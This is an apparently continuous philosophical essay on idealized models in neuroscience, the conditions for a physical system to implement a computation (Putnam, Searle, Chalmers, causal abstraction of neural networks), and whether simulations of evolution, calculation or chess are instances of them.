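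Povich raises a different objection, against Bokulich and others who tie explanation to what-if questions. A model can be used to answer such questions reliably only if it correctly represents what the phenomenon depends on. On this view, Bohr's model explains the spectral lines because the energy does depend on the charge and on a whole number in the way the formula states. The orbit helped Bohr find the formula, but the model is wrong about the orbit.

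This account seems better because it also explains where the model fails. Physicists of the early 1920s could not extend Bohr's model to ordinary helium, which has two electrons. The model can explain why hydrogen's lines lie where they do and how they would move if the nucleus were different, but not what the electron is doing.

### Unlike neurons with one equation

Neuroscientists have a puzzle much like the one about fluids. In 1948 Hodgkin passed steady currents into single nerve fibres from crabs and sorted the fibres into three classes by their response. Class I fibres fire slowly when the current is weak and faster as it grows. Class II fibres start firing only at a stronger current, and their rate then changes little. Class III fibres cannot keep firing. Neuroscientists have since found class I behaviour in the motor neurons of crustaceans, in the rat hippocampus and in most neurons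 of the mammalian cortex, although these cells differ greatly in their molecules. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen kinds of channel.

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, describes how mathematicians explained what these cells have in common. They start with a detailed model of a neuron's currents and simplify it. In such models, including Hodgkin and Huxley's, the variable for the opening of sodium channels responds much faster than the others. The modeller idealizes by treating this response as instantaneous, and combines the slower variables into one. This leaves only two variables, voltage and recovery.

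The simplified models of class I neurons all start firing in the same way. When the current is weak, the cell has a resting state and a threshold. As the current increases, these move towards each other, merge and vanish, and the cell then goes round and round a cycle, with one impulse in each round. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that any model in which firing begins like this can be transformed into a single equation:

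θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)·r

The angle θ marks the cell's place in its cycle, with the impulse at 180°, and θ′ is the rate at which it moves. The parameter r is the input current, measured from the level at which steady firing begins. If r is −0.1, θ′ is zero at −35° and +35°. The cell rests at −35°, and a push beyond +35° sends it once round the circle, through an impulse and back to rest. If r is above zero, θ never stops moving, and the cell fires √r/π times per unit of the model's time. Quadrupling r therefore doubles the firing rate, and the rate falls smoothly to zero as r does, which is class I behaviour.

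Ross argues that the equation fails the mapping requirement, because θ describes the state of the whole cell rather than any part of it, and r is an input from outside. Kaplan and Craver had dismissed the discovery of a similar pattern in other systems, saying that it "does nothing to explain the phenomenon we wanted to explain". Ross answers that in this case the similarity is the phenomenon to be explained. An inventory of a rat neuron's channels can explain why that neuron fires slowly, but it cannot explain why a crab's neuron, with different channels, does the same. Ross grants that the equation by itself might only describe class I firing. The explanation also needs the proof that the detailed models all reduce to it.

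The proof is about models, however, so it applies to a real neuron only if an accurate model of that neuron, based on measurements of its currents, starts firing in the required way. The explanation therefore depends on the detailed models, even though it omits their details. It also depends on the way rest and threshold merge as the current rises, which the cells share. This is a fact about how their causes work together, not about any one part. The equation is roughly a causal abstraction of the detailed models, meaning a simpler causal model that gives the same results under matching interventions. Ross has shown that an explanation of the shared behaviour can omit the channels, but it does not follow that it can omit causes.

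### The same division in different circuits

Chirimuuta's own case comes from vision. The primary visual cortex is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and its simple cells respond best to a bar at a particular angle. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel explained this by the arrangement of each cell's inputs from an earlier relay station. But if an experimenter adds a horizontal bar to the vertical bar that a cell prefers, the cell's response drops, although the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel described gives no reason for this. In 1992 David Heeger proposed that cells also damp one another:

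Ēᵢ = Eᵢ / (σ² + ΣE)

Eᵢ is the drive that cell i receives from its own inputs, ΣE is the total drive for all the cells in the neighbourhood, σ² is a constant and Ēᵢ is the cell's response. Suppose that σ² is 1 and a vertical bar gives the cell a drive of 10 and its neighbours none. The response is 10/(1 + 10), or 0.91. If a horizontal bar is added and gives the neighbours a total drive of 10, the cell's response falls to 10/(1 + 20), or 0.48. Neuroscientists call this operation normalization.

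In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini suggested that inhibitory signals produce the effect by making the cell's membrane leakier. Later experiments counted against this mechanism, because a drug that blocks such inhibition did not abolish the effect. Meanwhile, other researchers found that the same formula fitted the retina, hearing, attention and the fly's sense of smell, and that different circuits carried out the computation in different ways. By 2012 Carandini and Heeger were presenting normalization as a "canonical neural computation", an operation that the brain uses repeatedly through different mechanisms.

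Chirimuuta argues that so many different circuits normalize their responses because doing so helps them transmit information. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to look alike, so neurons that passed on their input unchanged would send mostly redundant signals. Simulations by Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed that normalization makes the responses of neurons in early vision and hearing more independent. The explanation can also be used to answer what-if questions. If the statistics of the images changed, the best way to encode them would change too, and there is evidence that the visual system adjusts to such changes quickly. Chirimuuta therefore counts the explanation as causal by Woodward's standard, although it describes no mechanism.

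One of two mechanist replies comes from Wajnerman Paz (2017), who argues in *Pluralistic Mechanism* that the formula is itself a mechanistic model, which keeps whatever makes a difference to the damping and omits the rest. The effect of the horizontal bar depends on whether a circuit divides, but not on how it carries out the division. On this view, the formula's omissions are no objection to mechanism.

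Wajnerman Paz also doubts that a single benefit can explain why normalization is so widespread, because normalization does at least six different jobs. In the retina it keeps the eye sensitive over a huge range of brightness, while in the fly it helps with recognising a smell whether faint or strong. If differences between circuits rule out a single mechanistic explanation of why normalization is widespread, differences between its jobs should rule out a single explanation in terms of benefit. *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* offers accurate estimation as a possible common benefit. Neurons that estimate what is in front of an animal as accurately as possible from noisy signals would follow Heeger's formula, though exactly only for simple stimuli. The proposal would help Chirimuuta, but it covers only the senses.

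Recordings from monkeys show that the formula is also an idealization. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1* reports that normalization processes differ in scale, tuning and timing between small circuits within the primary visual cortex, although researchers often assume that a single process acts on all the cells in an area. In the formula with one common pool, as in the cortex, each cell's response depends on its neighbours' activity. The formula explains why a second bar weakens a cell's response, but not when the weakening begins or why it differs between layers.

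Chirimuuta observes that neuroscientists sometimes speak of a computation as a model and sometimes as something the circuit itself does. The 2014 article takes the second view. According to Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Chirimuuta's later book *The Brain Abstracted* warns of the dangers of taking the results of simplification literally, and its main target is computational models of the brain. The change matters because a circuit's fit to a formula does not establish that the circuit computes it. A planet's path also fits an equation, but we don't conclude that the planet is calculating it. If a group of neurons does compute a quotient, something more than its agreement with Heeger's formula must make that true.

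## What it takes for a physical system to have a computational structure

The visual cortex may compute Heeger's formula, or it may only fit the formula as the path of Mars fits an ellipse. Which is true depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, that is, for the system's own causes to carry out the computation's steps. The mathematical theory of computation does not settle this, because it deals with abstract machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that the relation between those machines and physical ones lies outside the theory.

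The simplest account relies on matching the states of a physical object to those of a finite-state automaton, which consists of a list of states and rules for moving between them. A traffic light, for example, goes from green to amber, from amber to red and from red back to green. On the matching account, an object implements this automaton if someone can pair the object's states with green, amber and red so that the object goes through them in the right order. By this test, a rock implements the automaton just as the lights at a road junction do.

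### A rock that works as a traffic light

Hilary Putnam argued for this result in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), as part of his case against his earlier view that a mind is a kind of computation. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) goes through the proof step by step. The premise is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly. A rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 can be divided into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of exact states the rock goes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second, and so on to s7. These sets do not overlap, because no exact state occurs twice.

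Putnam's automaton alternates between A and B. If we label the rock A whenever it is in state s1, s3, s5 or s7, and B whenever it is in state s2, s4 or s6, then by 12:07 it will have gone through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. With different labels, it would have gone through the states of a traffic light.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
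| The rock's state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Labels for Putnam's automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Labels for a traffic light | green | amber | red | green | amber | red | green |

Matching a longer run of an automaton only requires dividing time into more slices. So on the matching account, the rock implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input. If the right computation were enough for a mind, as Chalmers holds, the rock would have a mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) extends the point to clouds, rivers and the economy, and uses it to argue against the idea that computation alone could make a machine conscious.

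The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion by a shorter argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it was "isomorphic with the formal structure of Wordstar", meaning that the two matched step for step. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs.

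Searle was mainly interested in why anyone could describe a wall as running WordStar. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer's states need only be ones that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, which is why people seriously propose that a computer could be made of cogs, water pipes or trained pigeons. Searle concluded that nothing computes except relative to an observer who interprets it that way, whereas hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks about them. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation would probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, but thought that computation would still depend on an observer.

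### Chalmers's conditions

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) gives a stricter definition, on which a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The system's transitions must be reliable. If the computation goes from state A to state B, then the system would go into a state that matches B if it were in a state that matches A, however it had got there. Harnad's *The Causal Topography of Cognition* is one of twelve responses published with the paper.

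Putnam's rock fails this condition. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have entered an exact state that belongs to none of the seven sets. The labels provide no basis for predicting what it would have done next, because they only record what happened in those seven minutes. An automaton also has rules for states it does not visit on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

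Chalmers then repaired the argument on Putnam's behalf. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that ticks reliably through a long series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays where someone puts it, such as a mark on the surface. With the dial at 1, we label the successive ticks green, amber, red, green and so on. If the automaton has other states that this run never visits, we use those to label the ticks with the dial at 2. Every rule of the automaton then holds reliably, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers replied that such automata have almost no structure to implement, because each one, like a wind-up toy, runs through a fixed sequence of states until it goes into a loop.

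A physical system is less likely to implement an automaton with inputs by accident, because the same state has to lead to different successors depending on the input. But this requirement is still too weak. A device could print 0 whatever number someone types and also keep a record of everything typed. Each history of inputs would leave the device in a different physical state, so someone could label each physical state with the state a chosen automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Under this labelling, the device implements even an automaton that checks whether each number is prime and then prints 0 in either case, although the device has never checked anything. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but accepts it.

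All these constructions attach a single label to the state of the whole system. Chalmers therefore moves to combinatorial-state automata, whose states consist of many parts, each with a few possible values. A rule for each part determines its next value from the current values of the parts and the inputs. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, is an automaton of this kind, with the squares of its tape and its reading head as parts. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate physical region for each part, and every rule must hold reliably for every combination of values and inputs, including those that never occur.

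The requirements for having a computational structure grow quickly with the number of parts and values. Three parts with two values each have eight possible combined states. The rules assign one of the eight as successor to each of the eight, so there are 8⁸, or 16,777,216, possible sets of rules, and a system with random transitions would satisfy a given set about once in 17 million tries. Chalmers uses an example with 1,000 parts and ten values each, which has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combined states. Each must lead to one particular state out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so the chance that random transitions would satisfy the rules is at most one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰), or one in 10^(10¹⁰⁰³).

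This assumes a fixed assignment of physical states to values, but trying other assignments would hardly help. If each part had a million distinguishable physical states, there would be 10^(1,000,000,000) ways to sort the states of all the parts into ten values each, which is far smaller than 10^(10¹⁰⁰³). The transitions of real objects are also not random, so the figure is not a proof, and Chalmers concedes that one cannot rule out protons with an infinitely rich internal structure. But anyone who still believes that the wall has the computational structure now has to identify the regions that serve as its parts and check that their states follow the rules.

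Mark Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that transitions which never happen should make no difference to whether a system has an experience. If a program's run on one input is enough for an experience, then the rock, which matches that run state for state, should have the experience too. The objection has some force against anyone who derives consciousness from computation, and Chalmers acknowledges that a similar argument by Tim Maudlin needs a full answer. But it does not show that the rock runs the program, since a calculator with a broken 7 key differs from a working one even while both are adding 2 and 2.

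### Two routes to the same result

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give Chalmers's word "mirrors" a precise meaning by treating both the physical system and the computation as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines its value from the values of others. To run the model, one starts with the variables that depend on no others and works forwards until every variable has a value. In the simplest case, an intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

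Their example of a computation is a circuit with four binary inputs, A1 to A4, and three XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are the same and 0 when they differ. Gate B1 compares A1 with A2, B2 compares A3 with A4, and C compares B1 with B2. Psychologists have used a task with this structure since 1983. A person or animal sees two pairs of things, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. People and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons so far have not.

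Now let L be a detailed model, such as a neural network, and H a simpler one, such as the circuit. A function τ translates complete states of L into states of H, and a function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The pair is an exact transformation if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. The left side is the result of intervening on the detailed model, letting it run and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first, making it on the simple model, and letting that run. The two routes have to end in the same place. The matching account, by comparison, asks for agreement only on the run that actually occurs.

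If each variable of H also has its own separate group of variables in L, then H is a constructive abstraction of L. This generalizes Chalmers's idea of separate regions.

### Three gates in a small network

Geiger and colleagues show that a network of 13 variables implements the circuit. The network has four inputs, X1 to X4, followed by two layers of four units, here called H1 to H4 and G1 to G4, and an output, Y. ReLU(n) is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise.

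- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4) and H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
- G1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) and G2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
- G3 = ReLU(H1 + H2) and G4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)
- Y = ReLU(G1 + G2 − 0.99·G3 − 0.99·G4)

The translation matches the inputs one to one. B1 is 1 if H1 equals H2, B2 is 1 if H3 equals H4, and C is 1 if Y is zero. The G units correspond to nothing in the circuit.

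Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 1. The values in the first pair differ and those in the second pair match, so the circuit gives B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0. The network matches the circuit, as the middle column of the table below shows. The right-hand column shows an interchange intervention, which sets part of a system to the value it would have had with a different input. With the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the units H3 and H4 would be 0 and 1. If we put those values into the network while the actual input stays at 1, 0, 1, 1, the rest of the network runs as if the second pair were mismatched too.

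| | Input 1, 0, 1, 1 | Same input, with H3 and H4 taken from the input 0, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| H3, H4 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| G1, G2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| G3, G4 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Sum before the last ReLU | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 |
| Y | 0.01 | 0 |
| The network's value for C | 0 | 1 |
| The circuit's B1, B2 and C | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the circuit, the matching intervention sets B2 to 0. Then B1 and B2 are both 0, so C is 1, as in the network.

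With inputs of 0 and 1, two rows of arithmetic are nearly enough to check every other case, because the later layers depend only on the sums H1 + H2 and H3 + H4, each of which is 1 for a mismatched pair and 0 for a matched one. Before the last ReLU, the total is 0 if both pairs match, 0.01 if one does not and −1.98 if neither does. Y is therefore above zero only when exactly one pair is mismatched, which is also the only case where the circuit's answer is 0. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contains a larger version of the network, with three shapes instead of two values, and comes with code that checks its 81 inputs and the interchange interventions on them. Its last weights are −(1 − ε), where ε is a small positive number. If they were exactly −1, a single mismatch would give 1 − 1 = 0, the same result as no mismatch.

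The network and the circuit can disagree if someone forces H1 and H2 both to equal 1, which no input does. The translation would then map the equal units to a matched pair, but the rest of the network would add them and treat the pair as mismatched. With a matched second pair, Y would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network would output 0 where the circuit outputs 1. *Causal Abstraction* avoids the problem by leaving the translation undefined for values that no input produces. So the network implements the circuit over the states that its inputs can produce.

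### When the translation does the work

An engineer designed that network to give each gate its own units. Networks that learn the same task by training are less neatly organized. Geiger and a different set of colleagues trained one and could not find separate groups of units for B1 and B2 until they rotated the space of activations in a layer. A simplified case shows why rotation helps. If one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q, no single unit holds p, but adding the two and halving the sum gives p, and moving both units by the same amount changes p without changing q. Geiger, Harding and Icard call a reversible redescription of this kind a translation. On their definition, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after some permitted translation.

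Whether a system has a given computational structure depends on which translations one permits. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit in which one gate computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and another compares the first pair but connects to nothing. No gate compares the second pair. Still, a reversible translation turns this circuit into the three-gate one, because the result for the second pair can be worked out from the final answer and the result for the first pair. Interventions also translate, but in a strained way. Setting B1 to 1 requires fixing the unconnected gate at 1 and replacing the other gate with one that compares only A3 and A4, which one might fairly call building a new circuit.

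In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on the translations, any neural network that solves a task implements any algorithm for the task, under a few modest assumptions. The main ones are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that the network has enough units to accommodate the algorithm. A sufficiently complicated translation can then use this information to make interventions produce the results the algorithm requires.

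Their experiments were more striking than the theorem. In one task a sentence introduces two people and then reports that one of them gave something to someone, and a language model has to supply the other person's name. The candidate algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues trained translations on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and measured how often the model and the algorithm agreed under interchange interventions. With powerful non-linear translations they agreed every time in models of every size that had random weights and had never had any training. They agreed less often in the two smallest models after full training, which had failed to learn the task. Rotations and similar linear translations came close to that only in a fully trained model. (The theorem says nothing about whether anyone can find the translation. For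 one algorithm in a simpler task, even the non-linear ones stayed near 50%, about the level of guessing.)

This is Putnam's rock problem again, but it is harder to dismiss because the agreement holds under interventions and not just on one run. The agreement now comes from the choice of translation rather than the choice of labels. Chalmers's count depended on labelling each region separately, but an unrestricted translation can mix all the units of a layer together before anyone attaches a label.

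One solution is to permit only linear translations, as most researchers who study the insides of networks do in practice. But nobody has a principled reason why a network should store everything linearly, and some small networks demonstrably do not. Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept every translation and ask how much the proposed algorithm explains. It explains something if it helps predict what the system does in new cases, and very little if the translation works only on the cases used to find it. For example, a child who really uses the three-gate algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces should also manage shapes and arrows.

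That is a reasonable policy for explaining behaviour, but it would not serve Chalmers's purpose. If every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, then implementing a particular algorithm cannot be what gives a system a mind or distinguishes one mind from another. Someone who wants to explain what a system is, as well as predict what it will do, has to restrict the translations.

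### Computing as a job

On Chalmers's definition, practically everything implements some computation. Any object implements a one-state automaton, and the solar system, with positions rounded off, arguably implements a computation of its own orbits. Chalmers thinks this is harmless as long as most things do not implement most computations. Gualtiero Piccinini disagrees and restricts which systems count as computing. *Physical Computation* (Piccinini 2018, first published in 2015) treats computing as something that certain mechanisms do, in the way that hearts pump.

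On this view, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate a vehicle according to a rule that depends only on differences between parts of the vehicle. A vehicle is whatever the mechanism works on, such as a string of voltages. An adding machine has this function because people build and use it to add. Mars has no function, so it computes nothing, however well an equation fits its path. A stomach has a function but does not compute, because its work depends on the chemistry of food. A computer's rule would be the same if high and low water pressure replaced high and low voltage, a property philosophers call medium independence. Neither Piccinini nor Chalmers includes representation in the definition of computation, unlike the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose slogan was "no computation without representation".

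The account gives a reason for treating the visual cortex and Mars differently, provided that normalization is part of what the cortex is for. It has trouble with borderline cases. When Piccinini set out the view online in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, a reader asked whether simple enzymes would count as computing, since they also respond to differences between portions of what they work on. Corey Maley argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that if medium independence is a loose requirement, too many things compute, and if it is a strict one, neurons may not. Piccinini has since moved towards a "robust mapping" account, which relies less on mechanisms.

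### Kanai and Ma's four relations

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) restrict the states instead, and their definitions distinguish four relations that people often confuse.

| Relation | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer reads the system's states as standing for the states of a target | A climate model, whose numbers people read as pressure and wind speed |
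| Implementation | The system's states correspond to those of a computation, and the transitions agree for all the inputs and disturbances that the computation covers | A system whose states an observer has cleverly coded so that they follow the computation |
| Intrinsic realization | As for implementation, and each group of states is a distinction that makes a difference to how the system itself behaves | A chip with two registers that update each other by the computation's rule |
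| Duplication | The system has the same relevant organization as the target and the same physical constitution | A biological copy of a brain |

Realization adds the important requirement that a grouping of states be the system's own, for which Kanai and Ma list five conditions. One is that the system's current group, together with the input and any intervention, must determine its next group. For example, a system might cycle through positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. Grouping the positions into odd and even meets this condition, because odd always leads to even and even to odd. Grouping them into {1, 2} and {3, 4} fails, because the system stays in the first group when it moves from 1 but leaves it when it moves from 2.

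They also give a small machine to try the definitions on. It has two binary variables, x and y, and takes a binary input u. At each step the new x is the old y, and the new y is 1 if the old x and u differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is x. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, then x goes through 0, 0, 1, 0. Setting y back to 0 after the first step keeps x at 0 throughout.

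Three devices can produce the same outputs. A chip with a register for each variable realizes the machine, since changing the register for y has the effect that the rules predict. A lookup table that stores the right output for every history of inputs does not, because nothing in it answers to y. The third device is a chain of gates in which the signal never returns to an earlier point, with fresh gates for every time step. It has something for y at each step but no single component that is y throughout. Holding y at 0 for a whole run means holding one register in the chip and a whole series of gates in the chain, so Kanai and Ma count the two as different structures. Geiger and colleagues, on the other hand, regard it as sometimes sensible to unroll a loop through time in just this way. Neither is mistaken about the devices. They differ on which interventions to count as the same. (Whether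 an ordinary computer simulating a four-gate circuit has the circuit's structure is a dispute of the same kind.)

The boundary between implementation and realization is less sharp than the table suggests. Kanai and Ma say that an observer's coded states may go wrong when someone perturbs the system, but their definition of implementation already covers perturbations, at least those within the computation's range. Realization must therefore add something about disturbances that the computation does not cover. This diagnosis seems right for the translations that Sutter and colleagues trained, whose variables belong to the translation at least as much as to the network. But the formal definitions cover only finite, deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Kanai and Ma concede that exact agreement is too much to expect of realistic systems.

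### What the describer chooses

Even the strictest of these accounts leaves some choices to the person describing the system. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), an earlier paper by the same pair, grants that every scientific account has to choose its variables and the system's boundary. Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the states, which conditions to cover and which translations to permit. *From Maps to Metabolism* concludes from considerations like these that computation is an observer-dependent description, not a property of the system.

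An electrical gate can compute different functions depending on how its voltages are read, but it can't compute every function. Suppose a gate has two inputs and puts out a high voltage if both are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise. An engineer who reads high as 1 and anything less as 0 has an AND gate. One who reads low as 0 and anything more as 1 has an OR gate. Both are right. But neither can read it as an exclusive-or gate, which gives 0 for two 1s, because two inputs at the same level always produce an output at that level, so two 1s at that level must give a 1. Of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs, this gate can compute exactly two, as long as the engineer reads inputs and outputs by the same code.

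The engineers choose a code, and the gate determines what it computes under that code. Searle is right that nothing in physics is labeled "0" and that somebody has to decide to treat a pattern on a screen as a letter, but it does not follow that somebody decides what would happen if the voltage were different. In a computer running WordStar, pressing the delete key changes one part of the memory and leaves the rest of the document alone. To show that the wall runs WordStar, Searle would have to find an action that would have the same effect on the wall's molecules, under the same labels, and do the same for every other key. The argument in *From Maps to Metabolism* needs only that an observer can find a mapping for some finite period, and Chalmers can accept that without accepting that the object implements anything complicated.

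Some of the remaining freedom is harmless. A laptop can run the text editor Emacs and a clock program at once, along with the many smaller computations that make them up, and Chalmers says that implementation is "interest-relative" only to the very limited extent that people may ask about any of these. The gate is more awkward, because AND is not a smaller part of OR. If the other components in a finished machine responded only to high voltages, Piccinini could say that the gate's function is AND. But Chalmers wanted causal organization alone, not functions or users, to determine what a system computes. Oron Shagrir argues that simultaneous implementation undermines computational sufficiency, because if one brain implements several complicated automata, each of them enough for a different mind, the thesis implies that the brain has several minds.

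## When a model is also an instance of what it models

A computer can run a computation that matches another system step for step and still lack what people care about in that system. In 1980 Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone. Computers can also simulate lactation without producing milk. Searle saw no reason why simulated understanding should be different.

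In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a friend of Sandy, a philosophy student, objects that a simulated hurricane does not flood the machine room. Sandy first answers that simulated people inside the program would find the rain wet. That assumes simulated people can feel, and Sandy later admits that it is pretty silly to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane. Sandy's better reply is that if every simulation were a fake, the sums that computers do would be fake sums, and only people could really calculate.

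The other friend is half willing to accept this but doubts that a cash register calculates anything when its gears mesh. Sandy answers with a line adapted from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: "Cash registers can't really calculate; they can only spin their gears." But by the same reasoning, cash registers can't really spin their gears either, because they only obey the laws of physics, and people can't calculate, because they only fire neurons. This reasoning would rule out all calculation, so we can't use it to identify what the cash register lacks.

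A machine may be able to calculate without thinking. The philosopher Larry Hauser reasoned that a pocket calculator he named Cal thinks, because Cal calculates and calculating is thinking. Most people would deny this conclusion, but Hauser found most ways of avoiding it unsatisfactory, because a standard strict enough to exclude Cal tends either to exclude people too or to be impossible to check. The premise to reject seems to be that calculating is thinking. People usually think when they calculate, but that may be true only of how people calculate.

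### Swapping the parts

Chalmers has a test that distinguishes a simulated storm, which is not a storm, from a simulated sum, which is a sum. A system's causal topology is the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what they are made of or how they affect one another. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include moving, stretching or shrinking the system, replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, and replacing a link between parts, as when engineers replace a mechanical connection in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

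Flying fails the test because an aeroplane on the ground is not flying, even if its parts interact as before. For digestion, Chalmers imagines replacing the parts involved one by one with pieces of metal that affect one another in the same pattern. Eventually no food breaks down and the body gets no energy.

The result for digestion depends on how we describe a part's job. The enzyme amylase splits starch into sugar. A metal catalyst that also split starch would help to digest a potato, just as a synthetic heart pumps blood. Each of Chalmers's metal pieces changes state when its neighbours do, as the original part did, but splits no starch. So a property can occur in several materials without being an organizational invariant. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns against treating evidence that different materials can do a job as evidence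 that any material could.

A calculator passes the test. Its maker can replace gears with transistors, and a programmer can replace the transistors with software that mimics them. Chandaria and colleagues point out that when someone types 2 + 2 into the simulated calculator and gets 4, the program has performed an addition as well as described one.

A model of a chess game can also be a chess game, provided that the system includes whoever chooses the moves. Accidentally knocking a knight onto a legal square is not a move, because nobody chose it. Two people can play with wooden pieces, images on a screen or letters on postcards, and checkmate ends the game in each case. A computer that simulates a game between two grandmasters, choosing moves in the style of each, produces a real game that other players can replay and criticise, though not one that the grandmasters played.

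Chandaria and colleagues list digital currency with the calculator, because a balance in a bank's computer buys groceries as well as paper does. But a perfect copy of a banknote has the same pattern as the original and is still a forgery, because what makes a note money lies largely outside it, in who issued it and who will accept it. Chalmers makes an exception for mental properties that also depend on outside facts, such as knowledge, since a person who knows that it is raining would not know it if the weather were dry. The materials can change without the money ceasing to be money if the system includes the bank, the shops and the customers, but the dollars in a program that only simulates an economy cannot buy real goods.

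Flying and digestion differ from the others in what counts as a case of them. An aircraft has to be off the ground and food has to break down chemically, and neither fact is part of an abstract pattern of causes. Addition requires only that the output depend on the inputs in a certain way. A simulation keeps abstract dependencies and discards physical details, so it preserves a phenomenon only if the phenomenon consists in those dependencies. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's storm proves nothing about the mind, because to use it we must already know whether minds are like hurricanes or calculators in this respect. Chalmers argues that they are like calculators, which is a separate claim and needs its own defence.

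### Programs that have offspring

Evolution is harder to classify than arithmetic because the familiar cases all involve living things. A biologist can model natural selection by tracking one number, the share of a population that carries a gene. If half the population carries a gene that gives its bearers 10% more offspring, the share in the next generation is 0.5 × 1.1/(0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5), or 52.4%. A program that repeats this calculation simulates evolution without containing anything that reproduces.

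In contrast, Avida, a platform for research on evolution, contains small computer programs that copy themselves. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how complicated abilities arise. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and it runs on its own simulated processor. The researchers wrote the ancestral program by hand. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing.

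A program copies itself one instruction at a time into a new stretch of memory. Each copied instruction has a 0.25% chance of changing into another one, and each copied program has a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The ancestor has 50 instructions, so it averages 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.225, mutations per copy. The population lives on a grid with room for 3,600 programs. A new copy goes into its parent's cell or a neighbouring one, and any program already there dies.

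The programs compete for processing time. Avida allocates it in units of one instruction each, so a program with a larger share copies itself sooner. The share depends on the program's length and on which of nine logical operations it can do on 32-bit strings. Lenski and colleagues set the rewards so that the two easiest operations each double a program's share and the hardest, EQU, multiplies it by 32. A program that does all nine gets 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) times the share of a program of the same length that does none.

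EQU compares two strings and writes 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ, as the XNOR gates in Geiger and colleagues' circuit do for single digits. The only logical instruction available is nand, which gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise, and EQU takes at least five of them. For the strings 1100 and 1010:

1. 1100 nand 1010 = 0111
2. 1100 nand 1100 = 0011
3. 1010 nand 1010 = 0101
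4. 0011 nand 0101 = 1110
5. 0111 nand 1110 = 1001

The last string has a 1 in the first and fourth places, where the originals agree. A program must also fetch the strings, store the intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

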